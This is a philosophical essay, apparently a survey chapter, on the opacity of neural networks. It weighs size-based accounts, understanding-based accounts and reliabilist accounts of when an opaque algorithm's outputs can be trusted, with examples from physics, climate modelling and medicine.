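Real networks have most of these properties at once, so testing each one separately may miss the problem. Duede and Davey attribute the opacity of trained networks largely to very high dimensionality combined with nonlinearity, along with the partly random way training sets the weights. On that account, size would be one of several causes.

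Søgaard replies that not all networks have all five properties. Some omit nonlinear functions and others use parameters with only two values, which leaves size, instrumentality and incrementality. Other algorithms, such as online random forests, also have these three. Online random forests combine the votes of many decision trees and update the trees as new examples arrive. Small ones are transparent, so instrumentality and incrementality don't produce inference-opacity, even together.

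This reply only partly succeeds. Some networks do without nonlinearity, but it may still contribute to opacity in the networks that use it, which include nearly all current language models. The example of the forests is also a problem for his own position. He lists online random forests as large models and adds that people usually consider some of the algorithms on his list inference-transparent. If a large forest is transparent, size isn't sufficient for opacity. He would presumably answer that only small forests are transparent, and that people are wrong to call the algorithm transparent without mentioning size.

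His other reply is that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, however instrumental it was and however incrementally it learned. He offers a bold empirical hypothesis: "No small models are inference-opaque." If it is true, the objection about combinations is much weaker, because a small network can have all four of the other properties at once.

### Models a person can run, and models a person can inspect

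Lipton had already tied transparency to size in 2016. He calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation that produces the prediction in a reasonable time. Simulatability in this sense is close to surveyability. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but Lipton thinks human limits are tight enough that people can disagree by only several orders of magnitude. The term has since acquired another meaning. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), it means how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of them, which doesn't require running the model.

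Lipton also noted that simulatability can be judged by the size of the whole model or only by the computation behind one output. In a decision tree, the two can differ greatly. A balanced tree with about a billion endpoints needs only 30 questions to classify a case, because each question halves the number of endpoints that remain and 2³⁰ is about a billion. Nobody could read the whole tree, but an expert could explain any single decision by listing the 30 answers that led to it. Whether Søgaard should call this tree inference-opaque depends on how one interprets the words "in general".

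Both writers conclude that the type of model matters less for interpretability than people think. Lipton says that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep decision tree.

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, holds that networks differ in kind from other models. He calls a model tractable if a computer can run it, intelligible if a person can inspect it piece by piece, even without grasping the whole, and fathomable if a person can take it in all at once (Lipton's "simulatability"). Simple linear regression is fathomable, long rule lists and random forests are only intelligible, and deep networks are neither intelligible nor fathomable. When a large linear model is obscure, Zerilli blames the limits of human attention and working memory. He says networks are opaque "in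 principle" because nobody can disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. But he calls this disentangling "practically impossible", which sounds like the same human limitation.

Søgaard objects to the role of linearity in this scheme. Take a small Naive Bayes classifier and add a rule that outputs "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear, so by Zerilli's standard the result should be unintelligible, even though it is easy to follow. This objection is somewhat unfair, since Zerilli says only that linear models remain intelligible, and his own table counts boosted decision trees, which are nonlinear, among the intelligible models. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, obscures this difficulty by incorrectly describing random forests as complex but linear. Still, if trees can be intelligible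 without being linear, Zerilli needs some other reason to exclude networks.

Søgaard adds that one can generally translate a network into a decision tree, so the two cannot differ in kind. The spam filter translates easily into a tree with three cases. If the sender is unknown, the score is the number of links minus 0.4. If the sender is known and there are more than two links, it is the number of links minus 2.4. If the sender is known and there are two links or fewer, it is −0.2 times the number of links. The three-link message from a friend gets 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, as before. The tree also shows that a friend's first two links slightly lower the spam score, which is hard to see in the nine parameters.

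The translation into a tree works because each unit is either on or off, and each combination of on and off units has its own formula. But the number of combinations grows very quickly as units are added. A network with 30 inputs and one middle layer of 30 units has 961 parameters, and its units can be on or off in more than a billion combinations, so the tree may be a faithful translation and still be far too big to read.

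*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people can run small models themselves. The study gave 1,000 online participants a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and a tiny neural network, with the arithmetic laid out step by step. Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no answer for one input. They then had to say what the answer would be after a small change to the input. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried answered correctly.

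| Model | Ran it correctly | Predicted the effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing. The 60% isn't impressive either, because if everyone who couldn't run the network guessed, only about a fifth of participants ran it.

This result does not refute the hypothesis that small models are never opaque. The participants needed only a high-school education, whereas Søgaard's definition concerns experts, who would have made fewer slips and might have turned the network into a short list of cases. The experiment also leaves open whether participants failed because the calculations were long or because of something about networks. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, where the same tree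 could take 17 operations for one input and 32 for another, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for the other two models. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but no other model in the study took that many.

### Exchanging the network for a shorter one

If size causes inference-opacity, the remedy is to find something smaller to examine. Søgaard notes that engineers can sometimes prune 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance. Pruning K3.1 Pro that much would still leave 140 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3's total and far too many to survey. Saliency maps, which give each part of the input a single importance score, are short enough to read, but Søgaard cites research that found them unreliable.

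He compares the problem to summarising a book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Shorter summaries also tend to contain more sentences that the original doesn't support. A small stand-in for a network faces the same trade-off, which Søgaard writes as a minimisation problem:

best θₐ = argmin over θₐ of [ Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θₐ‖₀ ]

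Here θₐ is the stand-in's set of parameters. For each test input i, yᵢᵒ is the original network's output, yᵢᵃ is the stand-in's output, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The term ‖θₐ‖₀ counts the stand-in's nonzero parameters, and λ sets how much each one adds to the total. The best stand-in has the lowest total of mismatch and size.

Suppose a stand-in with 10 parameters disagrees with the original on 30 of 1,000 inputs, and one with 100 parameters disagrees on 5. If each disagreement counts as 1 and λ is 1, the totals are 40 and 105, so the smaller stand-in is the better choice. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 31 and 15, and the larger one is better. The formula makes the choice explicit but doesn't set λ, which depends on how much a person can read and how much harm an error would do.

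Søgaard is optimistic about this approach because researchers have often trained small models to imitate large ones successfully. But his formula compares only outputs, so a stand-in that agreed with the original on every test input would get a perfect score for faithfulness even if it reached its answers in a completely different way. It would then be a poor guide to why the original gave those answers.

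He expects much less progress on training-opacity. For a network with n parameters and m batches of data, he estimates that there are at least m × n² interactions to summarise. With a million parameters and a million batches, that is 10¹⁸. Stein and Raidl describe the feedback that makes the number so large. The correction to each parameter depends on the current values of the others, and changing that parameter affects their later corrections.

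### Whether size is the only source

Even if Søgaard's test is entirely right, it shows only that large models are opaque. It doesn't show that every opaque model is opaque because of its size, just as the dangers of smoking don't show that every lung cancer comes from cigarettes. Søgaard acknowledges that he has "no proof" that size is the only sufficient source of opacity, because a proof would have to rule out every other possible source.

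The hypothesis about small models has to fill this gap, but it is hard to test because he never defines "small". If "small" means small enough for an expert to understand, the hypothesis is true by definition. If it means having few parameters, the hypothesis could be false, but then some of his replies look weaker. When a long chain of thresholds or a complicated mixture of inputs seems opaque, he attributes the opacity to size. That is reasonable for the chain but less obviously right for the mixture, since a few parameters can combine in simple or difficult ways. He concedes in a footnote that a product of shifted sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers, but he maintains that only how many waves or numbers there are can make a model opaque.

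Adding parameters can even make a network easier to understand. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a toy network that generalised better and used a more intuitive algorithm after it gained a neuron, because it could then split each input into a positive and a negative part. This is a single toy example, and the paper doesn't present it as proof, but it suggests that parameter count is only a rough measure of how hard a model is to understand. The network whose 961 parameters turn into a billion cases suggests the same.

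The evidence for the hypothesis is that Søgaard found no counterexample in the literature. This is some evidence, but people who write about small models have often chosen them because they are easy to explain. A better test would be to train small networks on tasks where nobody knows in advance what method training will find, and then ask experts to explain the trained networks. A single network that the experts could run by hand but not explain would refute the hypothesis.

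## The view that opacity is a lack of understanding, whatever the size

If someone has run a small network by hand and still can't say why it gave its answer, the number of steps isn't the problem, because they have surveyed all of it. Beisbart, a philosopher at the University of Bern, thinks that opacity is fundamentally this kind of lack of understanding. He writes about computer simulations but says his account also applies to machine learning. He reached it by looking for faults in the definitions of opacity given by Humphreys and by Durán and Formanek.

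### How large is an element?

Humphreys called a process opaque to anyone who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Beisbart asks how large an element is. A climate simulation could count as one computation that solves some equations, as a series of computations that each give the climate on a particular date, or as a vast number of individual additions.

He argues that Humphreys's account has a problem whether the elements are large or small. If they are large, they are clearly relevant, but there are few of them. A simulation of the years 1990 to 2100 has about 110 yearly results, and a scientist can read them all in the output, so the simulation isn't opaque to her. If the elements are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Scientists use instruments without knowing much about how they work, and Humphreys wrote that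 ignoring details can improve understanding. So the simulation may not count as opaque on this reading either.

The first half of this dilemma works less well for a neural network. The large elements of a climate simulation are easy to know because they have labels such as temperature and rainfall. GPT-3 has only 96 blocks, and a computer can print each block's output. But that output is a row of 12,288 numbers for every token, and a person looking at a row generally can't say what it stands for.

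Durán and Formanek avoid the dilemma because, on their account, knowing a step means having checked that it is correct, and a person has to check the whole computation. It therefore makes no difference how the computation is divided into steps. Anyone who treats a simulated year as one step still has to check that year by hand, which is already too much for a person to do.

Beisbart agrees that nobody can do this, but says modellers have always known it. They call the job of showing that a program solves its equations correctly "verification", and they usually do it by testing the program on problems with known solutions. He mainly objects that the definition equates opacity with one of its causes and so leaves out the others.

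His example is a super-scientist called Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable v was above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier v was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. But she may not realise that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened if one calculation had gone wrong.

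The example isn't very convincing for a single step. If the rule is that the new v is the sum of the three earlier values, Susan must have used that rule to check the step, so she knows where the result came from. The example works better for a long computation, where she could confirm a billion steps without seeing which few of the early values determined the result.

### Knowing why and understanding why

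Beisbart defines the use of a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult "to know and to understand why the outcome has arisen". A method is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are. He has in mind scientists who have built the program and just run it for the first time, so they know its variables, equations and code.

One run of HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office, predicted that the sea would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart thinks it is fairly easy to know why. The explanation is the starting conditions, the model's equations and the fact that the program solves them well enough. Drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, he says that understanding why also requires the ability to reason about similar cases in both directions. A scientist who understood the 0.44 metres could say how the figure would change if the model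 treated clouds differently, and what change would give 0.32 metres instead, which hardly anyone can do for a climate model.

Checking a model's calculation is different from understanding the model, even for the tiny spam filter with nine parameters. A friend's message with three links scores 0.6. The score falls to −0.4 if the friend removes one link, then rises to −0.2 if the friend removes another. Somebody who has rewritten the filter as three cases can see this at a glance, but somebody who has only checked the forward pass for the original message can't. Still, anyone can get from checking to understanding in a few minutes, and by Beisbart's standard the filter is barely opaque.

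Beisbart's definition makes opacity a matter of degree. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that Humphreys's definition allows for degrees too, since the same process can be less opaque to someone who has learned more about it or has greater abilities. San Pedro's degrees depend on how much of the process a person knows, while Beisbart's depend on how hard it is to understand the outcome.

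Size still matters in this account, since Beisbart says there are too many computations for anyone to grasp how the arithmetic produces an outcome. But a scientist who could reliably answer the questions about clouds from her knowledge of the climate model wouldn't need the arithmetic. The simulation would no longer be opaque to her, even though it would have as many steps as before.

One objection is that scientists can answer such questions by changing the program and running it again. Beisbart replies that this takes a lot of computing time. He cites about four hours of processor time for one simulated month in a low-resolution version of HadCM3. At that rate, simulating 110 years would take 220 days. He adds that repeated runs mostly give scientists a rough idea of the direction of an effect, such as that more of one thing brings more rain, when they often need a number.

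The point about the resources a run takes doesn't apply to most neural networks, because anyone with access can change a word or a pixel and get a new answer within seconds. If running a network counted as understanding it, hardly any network would be opaque. A stricter test, whether a person can predict the result of the next run, seems closer to what Beisbart wants. A doctor who tries a hundred altered photographs on a skin-cancer detector learns a hundred facts, and she has begun to understand the detector if she can predict its answer to the next photograph.

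### Knowing which procedure is running

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva detects about 600 million particle collisions a second, and its physicists discard all but about 100. When one group considered letting deep networks do the sorting, some physicists called the change "a nightmare", because they wanted to be able to check the procedure that threw the rest away. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses this case to argue that scientists need to say which kind of transparency they are missing. She distinguishes three:

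- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

People can understand one aspect of a program without understanding the others. A programmer may know the method a program uses to sort names alphabetically without having seen its code. The reverse can happen with climate models, which accumulate what programmers call kludges, patches that make the model work but have no basis in theory. A programmer can read every line of the code, but the patches may have changed the overall algorithm into one that nobody can state.

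Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one the network ends up with. Duede and Davey say there is nothing mysterious about the first, which students in introductory courses often have to program themselves. People generally can't state the second.

In these terms, Appel and Haken's program had functional and structural transparency, and the only thing they couldn't do was follow a month of computing in detail. The program's length made the run hard to inspect but didn't hide the procedure. The network that Duede and Davey imagine in its place has neither kind of transparency.

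Duede and Davey add a case in which both kinds of system work together. A language model writes a proof in a formal language that is too long for anyone to read, and nobody knows how the model found it. Mathematicians then run a proof-checking program, and at any moment they could in principle say something like "it is now checking inference 15,435, which should follow by modus ponens", the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Duede and Davey hold that the mathematicians would then know the theorem by reason alone. Neither the proof's length nor the model's opacity would prevent this, because people understand the checker's procedure.

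The examples so far fit into a table, with one gap.

| | People know the procedure | People don't know the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Short enough to check by hand | The spam filter | No agreed example |
| Too long to check by hand | The four-colour program | A network trained on the same graphs |

Duede and Davey compare the two systems in the bottom row. Their comparison is good evidence that a computation can be too long to survey without being opaque in the way that networks are. But both systems are long, so the comparison doesn't show whether a short computation could be opaque in that way. Showing that this is possible would require an example for the empty cell, and Søgaard hypothesizes that there isn't one.

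### How a network learns and what it has learned

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, also think that size is only part of the explanation. They compare physicists' networks with the simulation software for the collider's ATLAS experiment, which can involve about a million lines of code. They attribute the simulations' opacity to complexity. Networks are complex too, and one they discuss has five hidden layers of 300 units each, which gives 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, routes through those layers. But they write that "complexity alone does not seem to be the culprit". Scientists repeatedly adjust a simulation themselves, whereas a network adjusts its own parameters, and people lose track of how it came to succeed.

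This explains why nobody knows the procedure, since nobody chose it, but not why people can't work it out afterwards from the finished network. Søgaard's example of the untrained twin showed that a network that has learned nothing can be just as hard to explain.

Boge later distinguished not understanding how a network learns (how training changes its parameters) from not understanding what it has learned (which features of the data its success depends on). He thinks that simulations share the first problem and that only the second sets deep learning apart.

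His examples also come from particle physics. The network with five hidden layers had to distinguish simulated collisions that produced a new particle from similar ones that didn't. Physicists could give it quantities close to what the detector measures, such as the momentum of each track, or quantities they had calculated from these, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. Boge and Grünke report that the deep network did better with the basic measurements alone than shallow networks and decision trees did with both kinds of data. It had apparently found something equivalent to the calculated quantities on its own, but nobody could tell from the score alone what that was.

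Another group of physicists, Chang and colleagues, found a way to answer that question for a similar task. They reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity no longer carried any information, then measured how much worse the network did. For one version of a hypothetical particle, the network did no better than chance once the mass was removed. For another, it could still partly tell the collisions apart without the mass, and it fell to chance only when the physicists also removed a quantity related to the directions in which the debris flew.

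These results favour the view that opacity is a lack of understanding. The physicists learned what the network relied on, and could say what would make it fail, without making it smaller or reading its parameters. But they did not learn how the network extracts the mass from the tracks. They also had a list of quantities worth testing, because they could draw on decades of theory and the collisions were simulated. Boge worries about cases where a network picks up something new and nobody has such a list.

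### Representations that don't match human concepts

Humphreys himself moved toward this view. Alvarado and Humphreys (2017), in *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity*, call a representation opaque if it doesn't present the states of a system, or the rules for getting from one state to the next, in a way that people can examine, interpret and understand. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains how Humphreys applied this idea to deep networks, whose representations he described as implicit and distributed.

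A representation is implicit if people have to make further inferences to find out what it refers to, and for networks they often don't know how to make those inferences. It is distributed if many units together represent one feature and each unit helps to represent many. Suppose a network represents a vehicle's length and brightness with two units. Unit A holds the length plus the brightness, and unit B holds the length minus the brightness. If A is 5 and B is 1, the length is half their sum, which is 3, and the brightness is half their difference, which is 2. Neither unit stands for either property, so people can calculate both if they know the scheme but otherwise have to guess which combinations of the units mean anything. In a real network, the right combination may also stand for something that people have no word for.

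Beisbart objects that a system can be opaque without any of this. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. The states and rules are very clear, but people find it very difficult to understand why a game turns out as it does. The objection shows that representational opacity is not a complete definition of opacity. It is weaker against the size view, because a game becomes hard to follow when it has many cells and runs for many steps.

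Ratti accepts that networks have representational opacity but argues that it hinders only some scientific goals. His example is cancer genomics. A biologist who wants to explain a cancer needs to know which molecules do what, and in what order. To get this from a network, she would have to match its parts to biological entities and the relations between its parts to biological processes, which Ratti considers impossible. But a biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing what its units represent.

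This is right about explanation but probably understates the problem for classification. Ratti himself describes networks that separate cancer images from healthy ones by using non-medical information that somebody accidentally left in the image. If the test images contain the same information, such a network can classify them very well and then fail at another hospital. Someone who knew what the network had learned would expect this failure, so even a person who only wants correct classifications may have reason to ask what they are based on.

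Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that opacity depends on what a person wants to know. He counts an element as relevant if a person can cite it to explain what the system did, and he argues that different people need different elements. In his example, a bank uses a network to estimate the risk of a loan. The engineer who has to correct the network's mistakes needs to know about the variables inside it. A rejected applicant needs to know whether her income counted against her, and a regulator needs to know whether the network treats a foreign place of birth as a risk. Neither the applicant nor the regulator would learn anything from a list of parameters. Zednik says that their questions require "looking out" at the facts about people that the network has detected.

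Beisbart considered letting relevance depend on the person but rejected the idea, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked. Zednik largely avoids this problem by tying relevance to people's roles. A regulator who isn't curious still needs to know about the place of birth to do her job. But his approach makes the concept of opacity very broad. A system is opaque even to a bank teller who doesn't know in which order to type a date of birth, although a line in the manual would solve the problem. Creel sets such cases aside and considers only opacity that troubles skilled users and creators.

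### Whether missing meanings are an effect of size

Søgaard would attribute most of this to size. In his view, a unit seems meaningless because it combines too many variables, so this apparent lack of meaning is one way size makes a network opaque and needs no separate explanation.

Søgaard can also answer the comparison with the four-colour program. He measures size by the number of parameters, so a program that has few of them but runs for a long time is not a counterexample. The four-colour program took a long time to run, but its instructions were short enough for people to write and understand, and it applied the same few tests to every configuration. A large network has billions of separate numbers, and as far as anyone knows, they don't follow from a short set of instructions that a person could read.

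Boge and Grünke imagine a demon that calculates vastly faster than any human, and they assume it would easily figure out how any simulation or network works. Beisbart's Susan has similar powers, but he says she might still not understand. However, if she could also instantly calculate in her head what would happen in any altered case, she would pass his test for reasoning about such cases. Ordinary people would then seem to fail the test because they are slow, which is close to what Søgaard says.

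These replies are strong, but they share a weakness with his hypothesis about small models. That hypothesis is true by definition if "small" means small enough to understand. The two views make different predictions only if we define size without reference to understanding, for example by counting parameters or operations.

Using this measure of size, an experiment could compare systems of equal size. Researchers would train a small network and write an ordinary program with as many parameters and operations. Experts would study each for the same amount of time, then predict, without running it, how its output changes when the input does. Equal success on both would support Søgaard, but if the experts did well on the program and badly on the network, size couldn't be the reason. The experts must not have seen the program's design notes, since otherwise only one of the two systems would come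 with an explanation. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has trained networks small enough for this kind of test.

A different experiment could vary how many quantities a unit combines and whether the combination has a familiar meaning. Søgaard's account predicts that people will have little trouble understanding an unfamiliar mixture of three quantities and a great deal of trouble with a mixture of three hundred. If people found the mixture of three nearly as hard, the lack of a familiar meaning would be making units harder to understand, independently of the number of quantities.

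Large networks could provide evidence too. If researchers worked out the procedure of a network with billions of parameters, and people who had learned that procedure could then predict its answers to new questions, the network would no longer be opaque in Beisbart's sense, even though it would be just as large. Søgaard could say that people had understood a short summary and not the network itself, but he would then have to explain what they still didn't understand.

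## The view that an algorithm nobody can survey may still be trusted

A doctor who uses a skin-cancer detector has to decide whether to believe its output, whatever makes the detector opaque. Durán and Jongsma think she can have good reason to believe it even though nobody can survey the algorithm. They look for evidence that the algorithm is usually right, rather than trying to make it less opaque.

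They call this view computational reliabilism and take it from Durán and Formanek, who developed it for computer simulations in 2018. It is a version of the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 proposal that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone with good eyesight who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she doesn't know how the retina works.

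### Reliability and the evidence for it

Durán and Jongsma give the example of an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, they say, because dose-AI is a reliable algorithm, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares two probabilities:

P(T | R) > P(T | L)

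T means that the next set of results is trustworthy, R means that a reliable system produces them, and L means that they come from an unreliable process whose earlier results were right by luck. Good results are more likely to continue if a reliable system produced them than if an unreliable one got lucky.

Suppose two systems have each calculated 20 doses correctly. One gets 95% of doses right in the long run, and the other gets only half of them right but has been lucky. The chance that the next ten doses are all correct is about 60% (0.95¹⁰) for the first system and about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) for the second.

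The inequality is hard to dispute, but not much follows from it. It would still hold if the reliable system were right 51% of the time and the lucky one 50%. It also doesn't help a hospital find out which kind of system it has bought. For that, Durán and Formanek rely on four reliability indicators:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data.
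- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact, for example of a bad simplification.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** Methods that have worked before count in an algorithm's favour, and methods that have failed count against it.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results.

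Durán and Jongsma admit that some of these need adjusting, because they were meant for simulations. Verification is an obvious case, because dose-AI, unlike a simulation, has no equation for the right answer. Engineers can verify that the computer multiplies correctly, but to find out whether the doses are good they need validation, which means comparing the doses with what happened to patients.

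Expert knowledge is the indicator that interests Durán and Jongsma most, partly because an algorithm that is reliable in one hospital may not be in another. They mention IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, adds that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of Watson's outputs matched or came close to the judgement of local doctors. The mismatch is evidence of a problem, but it doesn't by itself show whether the program or the doctors were wrong.

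### From believing a result to acting on it

A justified belief in a result doesn't settle what a doctor should do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a preterm baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a potentially fatal infection. If it detects a raised risk, some cautious doctors will give antibiotics at once. Other equally cautious doctors will wait for the first symptoms, because they think the side effects of antibiotics are worth risking only if the baby has the infection.

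Suppose the algorithm flags 100 babies, and everyone agrees that about 20 of them will develop sepsis. Treating all 100 would give about 80 babies antibiotics they don't need, while waiting would delay treatment for the other 20. The doctors can trust the algorithm completely and still disagree about whether to treat, because they weigh these harms differently. Better evidence of the algorithm's reliability wouldn't settle that disagreement, and a complete explanation of its calculations probably wouldn't either.

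A system may also conflict with a patient's values, for example if it ranks treatments by how long patients survive and this patient would rather suffer less. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem here is a lack of choice, not opacity. They want such systems to offer several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss them.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) doubt that opacity is harmless. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, doctor and patient can't tell whether the recommendation depends on assumptions about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth. Listing several treatments only partly solves this, since the order of the list may depend on the same assumptions. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) agree that it is still an open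 question how much weight black boxes should have in treatment decisions.

### Whether the view needs transparency after all

Durán and Jongsma write in the abstract of their original article that computational reliabilism "does not require transparency", but they later write that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Véliz and colleagues asked how to reconcile the two claims.

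Durán and Jongsma use "transparency" to mean procedures that make the inner workings of a black box interpretable, usually with the help of a second algorithm, which they argue is opaque too. If transparency were strictly necessary, a hospital that had tested dose-AI on thousands of patients would still have no right to trust it until someone had built the second algorithm, which would defeat the purpose of their argument. But just before the disputed sentence, they propose transparency as an additional reliability indicator. They probably mean that it strengthens the case for an algorithm when it is available, in which case "necessary" is the wrong word.

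Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, reads Durán and Jongsma differently, summarising their position as the view that the usual methods for making medical models more transparent are necessary but not sufficient. In their response, Durán and Jongsma don't withdraw or explain the sentence, but they call reliabilism "a genuine alternative to transparency" and say that it doesn't require anyone to open the algorithm, which supports the milder reading.

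Some kinds of transparency don't involve a network's inner workings. Under a proposal called design publicity, developers disclose the goals and values behind a system, how they translated these into code, how well the system performs, and how its outputs change when they retrain it. For a program that classifies skin lesions, this would include which lesions and which ethnic groups appear in the training photographs. A dermatologist could use this information to judge whether the program is likely to work for her patients, without surveying the network. Design publicity therefore fits reliabilism well, though Durán and Jongsma don't discuss it in their response.

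### Overtrust, changing conditions and repeated errors

People tend to overestimate the reliability of systems that help them make decisions. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether transparency would give doctors some protection against this by letting them retrace a recommendation. Durán and Jongsma hope to address it by training doctors to judge whether an output is reasonable, understand the input data and its quality, and notice if their own skills decline. This training would help doctors catch a dose that is ten times too high, but it would help less with a subtle mistake, which is the kind a doctor might have wanted a machine to catch.

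Algorithms can also become unreliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that has correctly learned that patients from one postal district are more likely to have a severe cancer, because a toxic factory stands there. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, so the program may now overestimate the severity of cancers there, and some patients may have tumours removed that would never have harmed them. The program's track record won't reveal this, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues say only randomised controlled trials would expose the problem.

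Durán and Jongsma don't discuss the factory, but they complain that some critics treat their list of indicators as fixed when they always meant it to be open. They could add a randomised trial to the list, since it is evidence from outside the algorithm. The objection therefore doesn't refute reliabilism, but it shows that the original four indicators can all look good while patients come to harm.

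Grote, another commentator, suggests that medical systems should report how uncertain they are. Durán and Jongsma likewise accept this as a possible indicator, useful in combination with others. An algorithm's report that it is 90% certain still needs checking, like any other output. In the later *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma discuss epistemic humility, the willingness to acknowledge and share the limits of one's knowledge, as a condition for people and AI to work together.

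In *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang accepts Durán and Jongsma's main thesis, that opacity alone is no reason to distrust an algorithm, but raises the objection they answer least well. He agrees that doctors can be responsible for machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners, but he worries about what happens after a mistake. Hospitals reduce errors by investigating each failure and removing its cause, which may be impossible if the cause lies inside a black box. Lang asks whether doctors using software that is 97% accurate are supposed to accept that the other 3% of patients will continue to be victims. Retraining might help, but it could take many more repeats of the same mistake, and it might never work.

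In reply, Durán and Jongsma say that a doctor's responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards, and they return to training. But a well-trained doctor still can't say why the network failed. Durán and Jongsma could have pointed out that engineers can investigate many failures without looking inside the network. If most of a skin-cancer detector's mistakes involve photographs from one type of camera, sorting the mistakes by camera will reveal the pattern. But Lang is right about errors that share no feature anyone thinks to check.

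### Rudin's alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would keep black boxes out of medicine and other sensitive areas and use interpretable models instead. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, she also argues that an interpretable system could in principle replace any inexplicable one.

Durán and Jongsma object that more transparent algorithms don't guarantee better explanations or more justified trust. They argue mainly that a second algorithm used to explain the first is opaque as well. But Rudin isn't proposing a second algorithm. If a score sheet gives a patient two points for being over 70 and one for a fever, the sheet is the whole model, so there is no other model it could misrepresent.

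They also ask whether insisting on interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of medical AI, which is to process huge amounts of data quickly and reliably. This is a better objection, but it is an empirical one. To answer it for a particular disease, someone would have to build an interpretable model and a black-box model and test them on the same patients.

*Putting explainable AI in context* quotes the ethicist Alex John London, who replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train. He adds that medicine has always relied on treatments that doctors only partly understand, and that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. His argument is a better defence of testing than of black boxes, since hospitals can test an interpretable model just as carefully.

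A hospital has little reason to choose a black box if a readable model does about equally well. But if the black box finds many more cancers, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable deaths. Rudin's claim that a readable replacement exists in principle doesn't help a hospital that can't get one yet, and a replacement that grew to a million rules would no longer be readable.

### Justification from inside and outside

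In his 2025 restatement, Durán extends reliabilism to scientific algorithms in general and contrasts two kinds of justification. Internal justification requires someone to show how the algorithm reached its output, and the person who believes the output needs reasons to think that the algorithm really reached it that way. Under external justification, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it was produced by a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time.

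Durán adds that a good record isn't enough for reliability. The algorithm must have a propensity to be right, meaning that it would usually be right over a suitable range of cases. A dosing program that has only been used on adults may have a perfect record and still be dangerous for children.

Taken literally, the external definition has odd consequences. A doctor who trusts a reliable program on a whim is justified. A doctor who trusts an unreliable program after studying excellent but misleading test results is not. Defenders of reliabilism may accept this, but a hospital can judge a program only by the evidence it has. In practice, its decision to trust a program therefore depends on the indicators, which Durán now sorts into three types.

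The first type is technical performance, which covers error rates, validation, data handling and lessons from past failures such as the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. The second is scientific practice, meaning how far the algorithm uses expert knowledge and accepted theories. The third is what he calls the social construction of reliability, in which other researchers debate the algorithm's results, try to replicate them and decide whether to accept them.

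Durán illustrates the last two types with BenevolentAI, a system that proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The system used established knowledge about how diseases, genes and drugs are related. Other researchers then warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, and the team that had used the system largely accepted this concern. Durán allows that scientists could also come to believe a system with no biology built in, once clinical trials had supported its proposal. But then the trials would justify the belief, and the algorithm's reliability would hardly matter.

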